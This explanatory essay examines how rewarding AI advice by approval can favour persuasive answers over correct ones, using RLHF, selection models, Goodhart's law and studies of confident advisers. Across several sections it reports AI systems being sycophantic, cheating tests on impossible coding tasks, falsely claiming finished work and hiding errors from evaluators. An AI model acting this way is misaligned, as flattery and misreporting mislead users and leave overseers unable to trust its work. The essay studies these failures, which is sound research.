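# When AI advice is hard to check: how persuasiveness can displace correctness

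## What makes advice hard to check, and how do AI advisers come to be judged by approval?

Advice is a judgement offered to help someone make a decision. The recipient often soon finds out whether it was good, as when a driver tries to start the car after a mechanic's repair. Advice on strategy, public policy, forecasting or the direction of research is seldom tested this way. There is usually no ground truth (an answer known to be right, against which someone could score the advice) when it matters, so people judge the advice by how good it seems. This old problem takes a new form with artificial intelligence, because developers train language models largely by rewarding answers that evaluators like. An evaluator is any person or system that decides whether advice is good, such as a paid rater, a client, a reviewer or another model. Such training may favour persuasiveness, the power of advice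 to win approval or change a belief whether or not it is correct.

Suppose the board of an AI company must decide whether to delay the release of a new model, and two advisers have each written a memo. Memo A recommends delay, gives 55% confidence that this is the better choice, and lists what nobody yet knows: how the model behaves on very long tasks, whether a competitor will release first, and how closely the company's tests resemble real use. Memo B recommends release on schedule, which most of the directors already favored. It reads well and expresses no doubts. On the day of the meeting, the directors know which memo they prefer, but they have no way to tell which recommendation is correct.

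A factual claim is correct if it is true, and a recommendation is correct if it was the best choice given the information available when the adviser made it. A release that goes badly therefore does not by itself prove memo B wrong, and assuming that it does is a form of outcome bias.

### Why the board cannot simply check

Checkability is how reliably, easily and soon an evaluator can find out whether advice is correct. Advice on the board's question is hard to check in all three respects, for four reasons.

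Any harm the model causes may not surface until a year after release, when the directors have long since paid the adviser and perhaps hired the same one again. The board also never observes the alternative. If it delays and nothing bad happens, nobody learns whether an immediate release would have gone just as smoothly. Chance can also make bad advice look good. If an immediate release carried a one in ten risk of serious failure, and that was far too much, it would still go well nine times out of ten and memo B would look vindicated. The directors may also disagree on the criteria, which more facts would not settle. One might give up a year's revenue to halve a small risk of disaster, while another would not. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways in which a question can lack a single right response. It can be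 ambiguous, with too little information to fix one interpretation (safe for whom, and against what?), or vague, with no clear line to draw (how small a risk counts as safe?).

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is more verifiable when, for example, people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the result tracks quality with little noise. A developer with such a check can test a thousand answers to one problem, while the board acts only once.

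Different kinds of advice run into these obstacles to very different degrees.

| Advice | When the result comes | Can anyone see the alternative? | Role of chance | Agreement on criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | At once with proof-checking software, later with human readers | No need | None | Nearly complete |
| Program with tests | Seconds or minutes | Yes, by running a rival program | Small | High for whatever the tests cover |
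| Medical recommendation | Days to years | On average, in trials; never for one patient | Considerable | Broad, though patients weigh side effects differently |
| Forecast | On a date fixed in advance | Usually no need | Large for one forecast, smaller over hundreds | High if the question is precise |
| Policy recommendation | Years | Rarely, by comparing similar places | Large | Low |
| Safety assessment of an advanced AI | Perhaps only after deployment | No | Large | Low |

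The order is rough. A forecast about the next decade takes longer to check than most prescriptions, but once the date arrives, almost everyone agrees on how to score it. Items in the upper rows also take some judgement to check. A program, for example, can pass every test and still meet the customer's needs poorly. The forum post *benchmarking real work* argues that common software benchmarks undersample the parts of the job that are hard to evaluate, and so may overestimate what AI can do on long projects.

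*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls tasks at the two ends of the range crisp and fuzzy, following Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.) A task is crisp when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria of success, and competent experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people struggle to specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but they recognise one without trouble. The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which the paper calls hard to supervise. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike says that on such tasks the ground truth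 exists somewhere, but the supervisor usually doesn't get it and has to build proxies.

Safety assessments are among the hardest advice to check because nobody can safely run the decisive test. A developer would have to put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and see whether it misbehaved. Researchers therefore measure stand-ins, such as the model's honesty on test questions, and judge how well these predict its behaviour in dangerous situations. In most sciences, researchers eventually correct poor judgements of this kind. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that an aether carried light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to drop the idea, and the error did no great damage in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an accident could be what reveals an over-optimistic safety assessment.

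People disagree about how much of this work is hard to check. Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers have already made progress measurable in many areas of alignment, for example by having one AI system probe another for bad behaviour while a third grades the transcript. He calls that metric very imperfect but the best available. He concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks themselves, though it spent a good part of 2025 on them. How hard advice is to check also depends on who is checking it. A specialist may take minutes to find a flaw that a company director would never see in the same memo.

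### How ratings turn into a model's behaviour

Developers can train a model on a reliable check where one exists. The model attempts a problem, a program compares the answer with the known solution or runs tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) credits this method with large gains in mathematics and code, and lists alignment research, diplomacy and moral philosophy as fields where no such check exists. In those fields, developers turn to preferences, which "are what we reach for when there is no right answer," as Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on model training.

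The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, sets out the recipe. Developers start with a model that has already learned from examples to answer questions. They then collect comparisons: a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Raters cannot read the millions of answers that training requires, so the developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the scores have to satisfy, as nearly as possible,

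P(rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A))).

The formula uses only the difference between the two memos' scores, r(B) − r(A), and that difference reflects how raters voted. If three in four raters prefer B, the difference is about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. If they split evenly, it is zero.

In the last step the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity that it maximises is

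average reward − β × (drift from the starting model),

where the second term keeps the model from wandering too far in pursuit of a high score, and β sets how strictly. Neither formula has a term for whether the company ought to delay its release. Correctness can enter only through the raters, to the extent that they detect it and care about it. Lambert is blunt about this in his lecture: the reward model is "a proxy, not ground truth."

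Developers also reward qualities other than approval, and OpenAI lists correctness among those it rewards. But approval still affects training in several ways, including through feedback from ordinary users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. Sycophancy means fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants instead of to the evidence. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports OpenAI's early assessment that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledges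 that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's managers had faced a choice similar to the board's. The new model scored well on the standard evaluations, and users in a trial seemed to like it, but a few expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They could not say much more than that. Their concern was with tone and style, and nobody in the hands-on testing had explicitly flagged sycophancy. The managers sided with the users and released the model, which the company later called the wrong decision. They were luckier than the invented board in that the evidence came in over a weekend and the company could undo the release in about a day.

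Approval can also come from an AI judge, a language model that grades the output of a model or a person. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that much of the "human" feedback in today's training comes from such judges, and he reproduces a widely used set of instructions for one. The judge is told to compare two answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let length influence it. Accuracy is one of six criteria, and the judge has no answer key. Some developers give the judge a detailed marking scheme, or rubric, which helps to specify what they want, but the judge still has to apply it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) held the rubric fixed, varied the judge, and found that the choice of judge meaningfully changed the trained model.

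Ye and Benton studied a task close to giving advice. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to write 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in an alignment research project, with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 standing in for a human expert as grader. Training directly on the expert's grades raised them by 18 points. When Haiku 4.5 did the grading during training instead, the trained model achieved at most 39% of that gain before the expert's grades began to fall. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which scores from the judge used in training kept rising while scores from a better judge fell. Both results show a weaker judge's scores diverging from a stronger judge's, but they don't establish whether the stronger judge was right. Opus 4.5 graded the plans by reading them, so its grades did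 not depend on how any experiment turned out.

Leaderboards also select for approval, in a commercial setting. On the public site once called Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two answers and vote, and developers compete for the resulting rank. Lambert reports that the company behind it, now called Arena, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within about eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to businesses. The oldest form of this selection involves only people. If the directors enjoy memo B and hire its author again, while the author of memo A finds other work, the market for advice has selected for approval much as a reward model does.

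### Wrong, overconfident, or optimised to look right

People tend to run together three complaints about bad advice that call for different remedies.

Advice can simply be wrong. The author of memo A may have misread a test result and recommended a delay that the evidence did not support. Better information might have prevented the mistake, or a second reader might have caught it, and the modest 55% does not excuse it.

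Overconfidence is a fault of calibration, the match between how confident an adviser is and how often the adviser is right. An adviser who gives a hundred claims a 55% chance of being true, and is right about 55 of them, is well calibrated, though not especially informative. The adviser who wrote memo B expresses certainty, and would be overconfident if only seven in ten claims of that sort proved true, even if release was the correct choice. Readers can't detect this from a single memo, because they need a record of many claims with known results, which strategic advice tends not to produce.

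Advice optimised to look right is the product of a selection process. Memo B might come from a consultancy that has tried many styles and kept those that won repeat business. Its staff may believe every word they write. But the firm has dropped the habits clients disliked, including the errors clients noticed, and has had no comparable reason to drop the errors they missed. Training on approval can do the same to a model, and much faster. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument for models that are not scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Because the process requires no intent to deceive, a search for bad intentions could miss the fault. A longer record of satisfied clients would not reveal it either, because the process selects for client satisfaction.

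Current systems behave in ways that fit this description, though the cause is harder to establish. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, describes AI systems that, in his experience, oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and often seem to "try" (his quotation marks) to make sloppy or incomplete work look good, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. That is one researcher's experience, but Bowkis and colleagues cite firmer numbers from the developers' own documents. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The testers could count these cases because they knew beforehand that the tasks had no solution and that any claim of success had to be false, but the directors reading memo B have no such knowledge to check it against.

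## Why would rewarding approval favour persuasive advice over correct advice?

An evaluator who cannot tell which memo is right could choose one at random and get advice of average quality. Difficulty in checking advice therefore does not by itself explain why bad advice would win. For persuasiveness to displace correctness, choosing by approval has to do worse than choosing at random. A small model shows when it does.

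### Choosing the best-looking of sixteen memos

Suppose a board asks sixteen consultancies the same question and adopts the memo it likes best. Each memo has a quality Q, which is how close its recommendation is to the correct one, and a persuasiveness P. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a memo with Q = 1 is better than about 84% of memos. The correlation between Q and P is r. If r is positive, more persuasive memos tend to be better, and if r is negative, they tend to be worse.

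The board gives each memo a score

S = cQ + (1 − c)P,

where c stands for checkability and lies between 0 and 1. At c = 1 the board responds to quality alone, and at c = 0 to persuasiveness alone.

The highest of sixteen independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 1.77 × SD(S). Only part of that is quality. With normal variables, a memo's expected quality rises in proportion to its score, and the slope is Cov(Q, S)/Var(S). The covariance works out at c + (1 − c)r, which is the board's direct sight of quality plus whatever quality comes along with persuasiveness. Multiplying the winning score by the slope gives

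expected quality of the chosen memo = 1.77 × (c + (1 − c)r) / SD(S),

where SD(S) = √(c² + (1 − c)² + 2c(1 − c)r).

| | r = −0.5 | r = 0 | r = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.8 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| c = 0.2 | −0.49 | 0.43 | 1.16 |

A board that saw quality perfectly would score 1.77. When it can check most of what matters (c = 0.8), it does almost as well, however persuasiveness relates to quality (r). When it can check little (c = 0.2), its score depends almost entirely on r. If persuasiveness and quality are unrelated, the chosen memo scores 0.43, which is better than about two thirds of memos, but the board has lost most of the benefit of choosing from sixteen. If persuasive memos tend to be good, the board still does well, at 1.16. If they tend to be bad, it scores −0.49, worse than choosing at random.

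### When approval does worse than chance

SD(S) is always positive, so the chosen memo is worse than average exactly when c + (1 − c)r is negative, that is, when

r < −c/(1 − c).

The threshold is −0.25 at c = 0.2 and about −0.11 at c = 0.1. At c = 0.5 it reaches −1, the lowest possible correlation, so when c is 0.5 or higher the board cannot do worse than chance, however persuasiveness and quality are related. Low checkability alone therefore only dilutes quality. For persuasiveness to displace correctness, the two must also be negatively correlated, though the less a board can check, the weaker that correlation needs to be.

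Inviting more consultancies makes the outcome worse for a board on the wrong side of the threshold, because choosing from more memos magnifies whatever the score favours. With 1,000 memos, the factor 1.77 becomes 3.24, and quality falls from the −0.49 in the table to −0.90. With r = 0, the same increase would have raised quality from 0.43 to 0.79.

A board that knew c and r could protect itself by discounting the winning memo's score. Below the threshold, it would do best to adopt the memo it liked least. But to estimate r, it would need earlier memos of known quality, which are rare for strategic advice.

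This is a case of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law. The column for r = 0 illustrates regressional Goodhart, in which the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. *Embedded Agency* considers this probably the easiest form to beat, since a chooser can allow for the imperfection with ordinary probability theory. The board, however, has too little data to do this.

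Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work through nearly the same algebra. Their measure is the sum of a goal and a discrepancy, both normally distributed and possibly correlated. They find that pushing the measure higher keeps raising the goal, even though the two become almost uncorrelated among the top-scoring options, and they call this outcome benign. The result assumes that the goal varies more than the discrepancy. In the board's case, the goal part of the score is cQ and the discrepancy is (1 − c)P, so the assumption holds only when c is above one half. Harm was already impossible in that range, which excludes advice that is hard to check.

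Training a model on approval works through many small adjustments instead of one choice among sixteen, but a covariance decides the direction there too, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider any trait that an answer may have, such as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. If a system draws N answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest, the share of returned answers with the trait changes by

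N × Cov(trait, U^(N−1)),

where U is an answer's rank by reward among the model's usual answers, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Suppose half the answers endorse the belief, with an average rank of 0.6, while the others average 0.4. Returning the better-scored of two answers then raises the share of endorsements from 50% to 60%. If only 5% of answers had endorsed the belief, the same gap in rank would have raised the share to about 7%, so a model that almost never gives in to a false belief has little for training to amplify.

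For RLHF, the formula uses an exponential function of the reward instead of a power of the rank. Training can then amplify a tilt towards agreement but cannot create one, so the tilt must already be in the reward, which raters' preferences determine. Shapira and colleagues also show that the direction of the tilt can change as training optimises the reward more strongly. Endorsements may score lower on average and still become more common if a few of them score extremely high, and a developer who compared only average rewards would miss this.

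### Where a negative correlation can come from

Economists studied rewards for the visible part of a job long before anyone trained a language model. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills, and critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to raise the scores. In the model, an employee divides attention between a task whose results the employer can measure and one whose results it cannot. The best bonus for the measured task is proportional to

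B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder each task becomes as the employee does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the employee does more of it. If the tasks compete for the employee's attention, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus is smaller. It can be zero or negative even though the employer values the measured task.

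In their example, a builder renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's care or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without some of these. Because the builder can shift attention freely between the two, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to focus entirely on finishing on time. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage with no bonus, provided that the builder is willing to do some work without one. Similarly, an adviser's client can measure their own approval of the advice but not its soundness. In RLHF, the nearest equivalent to a fixed wage is to optimise less, so that the model stays close to where it started.

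Holmstrom and Milgrom do not derive a correlation between quality and persuasiveness, but a simple extension shows when their mechanism would produce a negative one. Let each consultancy divide its hours between analysis, which raises Q, and presentation, which raises P. If all of them have about the same number of hours but divide them differently, the memos with the best analysis have the weakest presentation. If they divide their hours alike but some have far more time or talent, the same firms lead on both. When half a firm's total hours varies independently of the hours it moves from presentation to analysis, the correlation is

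r = (variance of half the total − variance of the hours moved) / (sum of the two variances).

If the standard deviation is 5 hours for half the total and 10 hours for the hours moved, r is −0.6, well past the threshold at c = 0.2. Swapping the two standard deviations makes r +0.6. A client choosing among similar firms with similar budgets therefore has more reason to worry than one choosing between experts and amateurs.

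Rewards also change how the whole field works. If every consultancy learns that presentation wins contracts and shifts hours to it, the average memo gets worse, which adds to any loss the table shows. Prendergast (1999), surveying research on pay and incentives, reports that empirical work had found employees shifting effort towards the tasks that earn rewards. In the extreme case, people cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving her pupils the answers to state tests.

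Advisers can also win approval by agreeing with the person who judges them. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that employees have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective judgement. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarises the mechanism. A boss pays an employee to estimate a number. Nobody will ever learn the true value, so the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own rougher estimate. The employee then gains by finding out what the boss thinks.

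Suppose the boss privately puts the risk of a serious failure at 5%, while the analyst's work points to 12%. An analyst who doesn't know the boss's figure can do no better than estimate the risk well, because the boss is trying to estimate the same risk. An analyst who does know it is rewarded most for reporting 5%, and the boss learns nothing. If the boss is usually right, agreement and correctness go together on average and r is positive. But when the boss is wrong, agreeing means being wrong too, and those are the cases where advice could have helped most.

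Later work qualifies the result. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that a well-designed contract can obtain both effort and truthful reports, whereas Prendergast had concluded that a firm might have to give up incentive pay to keep its staff honest. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, describe the opposite temptation, in which people who alone know how good their information is may defy instructions in order to look competent. *Why Yes Men* objects that, under the theory, a boss should hide his opinion until he has the estimate, whereas real bosses with yes men usually announce theirs. The post suggests that such bosses have bosses of their own, who take disagreement among subordinates as a sign of incompetence. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, find that a contest among employees, which resembles the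 board's choice among sixteen memos, can also lead them to agree too much with preconceived ideas.

Even an adviser who is not selfish in the ordinary sense can favour persuasive advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who wants the same project to succeed as the client does, but gives no weight to what the client would gain by rejecting every project. If rejecting them all is moderately attractive to the client, the adviser leans towards projects that look better to the client, even when both would be better off with another, because the client might refuse the better project.

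### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an evaluator who, unlike those discussed so far, has no weakness for style or agreement. This evaluator cares only about results but sees just part of what an AI system did, such as a log file instead of the computer itself. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened from the visible part, then prefers whichever attempt seems to have gone better. Lang, Foote and colleagues prove that standard RLHF on such comparisons, even with unlimited data, rewards the system for how good the evaluator believes its work is.

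Their two central terms describe how looking good and being good can part. Let J be the true average value of a system's behaviour and J_obs its average value in the evaluator's eyes. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the work and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates it, so that

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

Compared with some reference behaviour, a system shows deceptive inflation if it looks better and the evaluator overestimates it more. It shows overjustification if it is actually worse and the evaluator underestimates it less, which means it has given up some real performance to make a better impression. The paper's example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could report last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan, but spends all of it on the report.

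The main theorem compares the behaviour that training favours with the behaviour that is truly best. It assumes that the same course of events always produces the same observations, that the favoured behaviour is not truly best, and that the truly best behaviour is not among those that training favours. Under these assumptions, the favoured behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It has a higher J_obs than the best behaviour, because training favours it over the best one, and a lower J, because it is not the best. Its difference J_obs − J is therefore larger, which by the identity above is possible only if overestimates grow or underestimates shrink. The argument does not assume that the system intends to mislead anyone, and it does not show how large the loss is.

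Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an AI agent that installs software while the evaluator reads the log. In one example, the agent can suppress error messages, so a log that doesn't mention a component could mean that the agent never tried to install it, or that the installation failed and the agent hid the error. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely, training teaches the agent to hide errors. In the other example, the ordinary log doesn't mention successful installations, but the agent can choose to produce a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator suspects that a missing entry means the agent skipped the installation, training teaches the agent to produce the long log. Making the evaluator more suspicious in general may therefore only replace hidden errors with padded logs.

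In simulations, the agent's behaviour switched at the predicted level of suspicion in both examples, with four exceptions in the second. The researchers then gave the training method a correct account of what the evaluator could see and believed. This produced the truly best behaviour in three of four settings where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Some ambiguity can remain even with a perfect account of the evaluator, because the evaluator has no basis for preferring one of two outcomes that look identical. Similarly, a client who reads only the final memo has no basis for preferring one analysis over another if both lead to the same memo.

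### Why persuasive advice may usually be better advice

There is a serious case against treating persuasiveness as separate from correctness, as these mechanisms do. Much of what persuades people is argument, and a good argument is evidence. A memo that explains why a delay would help, cites the relevant tests and answers the obvious objections gives directors grounds for believing it. Such a memo is also easier to write when its conclusion is true, because the supporting facts exist and fit together, and a critic is less likely to find a decisive fact against it. An adviser defending a mistake has to leave out relevant facts or hope that nobody asks about them. People who understand a question well can also often explain it well.

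If this is right, r is positive and approval is a reasonable guide. At r = +0.5, a board that can check very little gets 1.16, and one that can check nothing (c = 0) still gets 0.88, which is twice what the first board gets when persuasiveness is unrelated to quality. A client who tried to ignore persuasiveness would lose information. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, C₁₂ is negative when work on one task makes the other easier, and the best bonus for the measured task then rises. If an adviser can convince an informed client only by doing the analysis, a bonus for convincing the client also encourages the analysis. Lang and colleagues find that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the AI system behaves would not misjudge it on average, however little of the work was visible, though they call that case unrealistic.

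The argument is strongest for the parts of a memo that a reader can follow. A director who sees that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises has checked part of the memo's reasoning, and in the model this counts towards c as well as r. The argument is much weaker for confidence, fluency and agreement with the reader, which are no harder to produce in a wrong memo than in a right one.

A positive correlation may also disappear once approval is rewarded. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Longer answers may be better on the whole because informative answers take more words. A reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and optimisation then yields longer answers that are no more informative. This is causal Goodhart, in which producing a sign of quality does not produce the quality itself. The same could happen to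 citations, stated caveats or a section on objections, all of which accompany careful work until advisers learn that they win approval. In the model, a fall in r from +0.5 to 0 at c = 0.2 would lower the quality of the board's advice by 0.73 standard deviations without taking it below average. Researchers can measure r on questions with known answers, but a value from ordinary advice may not hold for advice optimised to please.

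### What the model leaves out

The bell curve assumption matters because it makes extraordinarily persuasive memos very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the discrepancy between measure and goal is normally distributed. If extreme discrepancies are instead common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the top-scoring options a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal. This can happen even if more persuasive memos are not generally worse. As long as persuasiveness and quality are independent, choosing by score still can't do worse than choosing at random, but searching harder for a high score can do worse than searching a little. The outcome can be worse when they are not independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large discrepancies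 tend to occur where the goal's value is low, so that value falls towards its minimum as the measure rises.

The score also assumes that a board relies more on persuasiveness when it can check less. A board could instead give both quality and persuasiveness little weight and leave much to chance. If the score gives quality a weight a and persuasiveness a weight b, with some random noise added, the condition for harm becomes r < −a/b. Noise brings the expected quality closer to zero but doesn't change the threshold. A board can move the threshold further from zero by giving persuasiveness less weight, so the harm depends on the evaluator's habits as well as on the subject.

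A single r is also a simplification. Some confidence may be a sign of knowledge, for instance, while complete certainty is a sign of ignorance. A board that always picks the most confident memo would then be choosing from the range where more confidence means less knowledge. *Embedded Agency* calls this extremal Goodhart and considers it harder to anticipate than the regressional form, because the change comes suddenly as selection gets stronger. Advisers may also work out how the board decides and write to exploit it, which is adversarial Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its 2022 experiments probably did not capture this, because the models were not powerful enough for such strategies, and cautions that its findings might not hold for models that are.

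Finally, using Q assumes that the memos have a true order of merit, which they may lack on a fuzzy task. Each director would then have a different Q and a different r, and a memo that displaced a more correct one for one director might be the best choice for another.

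## What do people go by when they cannot check an adviser?

In the model above, the harm from choosing by approval depends on how heavily an evaluator weighs persuasiveness and on whether persuasive advice tends to be better. Psychologists have studied both factors with human advisers for decades. They usually pick questions with known answers and hide the answers from participants, so they can vary how an adviser sounds without changing whether the adviser is right.

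### Confidence pays until the client learns the truth

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, giving a stock an 80% chance, for example, where the first gave it 65%. The two always leaned the same way, so they were right equally often, on 18 of 24 stocks according to Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*. The students still tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Two thirds would hire that adviser, according to a Wake Forest University press release about the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). Confidence also raised the students' estimates of how much an adviser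 knew and, in the third experiment, of how many stocks the adviser had called correctly. Price and Stone used the term "confidence heuristic" for the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

The students may have had a better reason than that. Because both advisers predicted the same direction for each stock, the overconfident one was closer to the truth on the 18 of 24 stocks that moved as predicted. Suppose each forecast is penalized by the squared distance between the stated probability and the result (1 if the stock rises, 0 if it doesn't). For a stock with a true 65% chance of rising, the average penalty is about 0.23 for an adviser who says 65% and 0.25 for one who says 80%. The overconfident adviser does better in most individual comparisons but worse on average, because the penalty for each miss is so much larger. Sah and colleagues, following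 earlier work by Keren and Teigen, mention this as one possible explanation of the result.

Their own experiments made the errors much easier to notice. In the first, 184 people, most of them students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, then saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. Better estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes. Each participant had one of four fictional advisers. The adviser was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them, and was either about 95% or about 30% confident. Participants learned the true weight after each of these five photographs. Confidence raised the accurate adviser's average credibility rating from 3.67 to 4.00 and lowered the inaccurate adviser's from 2.84 to 2.23. Confidence had no significant effect on how far people moved towards the advice, but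 accuracy had a large effect.

The second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser was. One group learned this for free after each photograph, and another never learned it. A third could buy the information for one lottery ticket, while each photograph could earn them at most two. The table shows how far people moved toward the adviser's estimate on average, as a fraction of the full distance, where 1 means they adopted the estimate.

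| Feedback on accuracy | Confident vs unconfident adviser | Accurate vs inaccurate adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 vs 0.63 (not significant) | 0.82 vs 0.53 |
| For one ticket | 0.77 vs 0.54 | Not significant |
| None | 0.93 vs 0.60 | 0.77 vs 0.79 (not significant) |

People followed accurate advisers when feedback on accuracy was free, and confident ones when it was not. When they could not see an adviser's accuracy, they were more cautious in rating the adviser than in using the advice. They rated a confident, accurate adviser 3.54 for credibility, compared with 4.41 when they could see the accuracy, but the adviser changed their estimates by about the same amount in both cases.

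People also checked confident advisers less. Of those who could buy feedback, 53% did so at least once if their adviser was unconfident, but only 35% did if the adviser was confident. The earlier model treated checkability as a fixed property of the question, but here it also depended on the adviser's tone, because clients who already believed the advice saw less reason to pay for a check. Checking less may be sensible when an adviser's confidence is honest, but it also means that clients catch fewer advisers who are confidently wrong.

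Similar reversals occur with witnesses in court. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes two experiments from *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney and colleagues, 2007). In the first, 48 students read a trial transcript with a key witness who was either certain or uncertain. The certain witness was more credible unless the transcript also showed the witness getting a time wrong by an hour and a half, in which case the uncertain one was. In the second, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They favoured the confident one until they learned that both had made a mistake about something else that day, then favoured the other. In two later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that credibility ultimately depended on whether a witness had shown good calibration. They conclude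 that people take confidence as a sign of being right only when they lack other information.

### Why visible errors may not be enough

In all these cases, clients penalized overconfidence only after learning the truth, but learning it isn't always enough. The students in Price and Stone's study knew how the stocks had done and still preferred the overconfident adviser. However, they had no money at stake and made no forecasts of their own, so they may have been less attentive.

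Competition between advisers seems to weaken the penalty further. In Radzevick and Moore's (2011) *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, some participants sold advice to others. Sellers were overconfident even when each was paired with a single customer, and more so when they competed for buyers. Overconfidence helped them sell. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reproduces a press report on what appears to be an early version of the work, in which four advisers competed over eight rounds to help buyers guess people's weights. Buyers could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers sold more from the start, and the others responded by becoming more precise. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

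Moderate overconfidence is also hard to detect from a record. Suppose an adviser claims 80% confidence in every forecast but is right 65% of the time. Over 24 forecasts, the adviser will be right about 16 times on average, compared with the 19 or so that 80% confidence implies. That shortfall is one and a half standard deviations, which could easily be bad luck. The expected shortfall reaches two standard deviations only after about 40 forecasts. A consultancy that advises a board twice a year would need two decades to make that many, even if every forecast had a clear result.

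Clients do not judge an adviser's record neutrally either. An adviser who makes a wrong prediction may be inept or merely unlucky, and confirmation bias, the tendency to overweight evidence for what one already expects, can distort what clients learn from the error (Leong, 2017). Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) found signs of this in an experiment on financial advice. Almost two thirds of participants made choices consistent with interpreting unclear advice to fit what they already believed, a pattern that reinforces first impressions of an adviser. Van Zant (2021) notes that many researchers attribute how common overconfident advice is to clients failing to hold advisers accountable for it.

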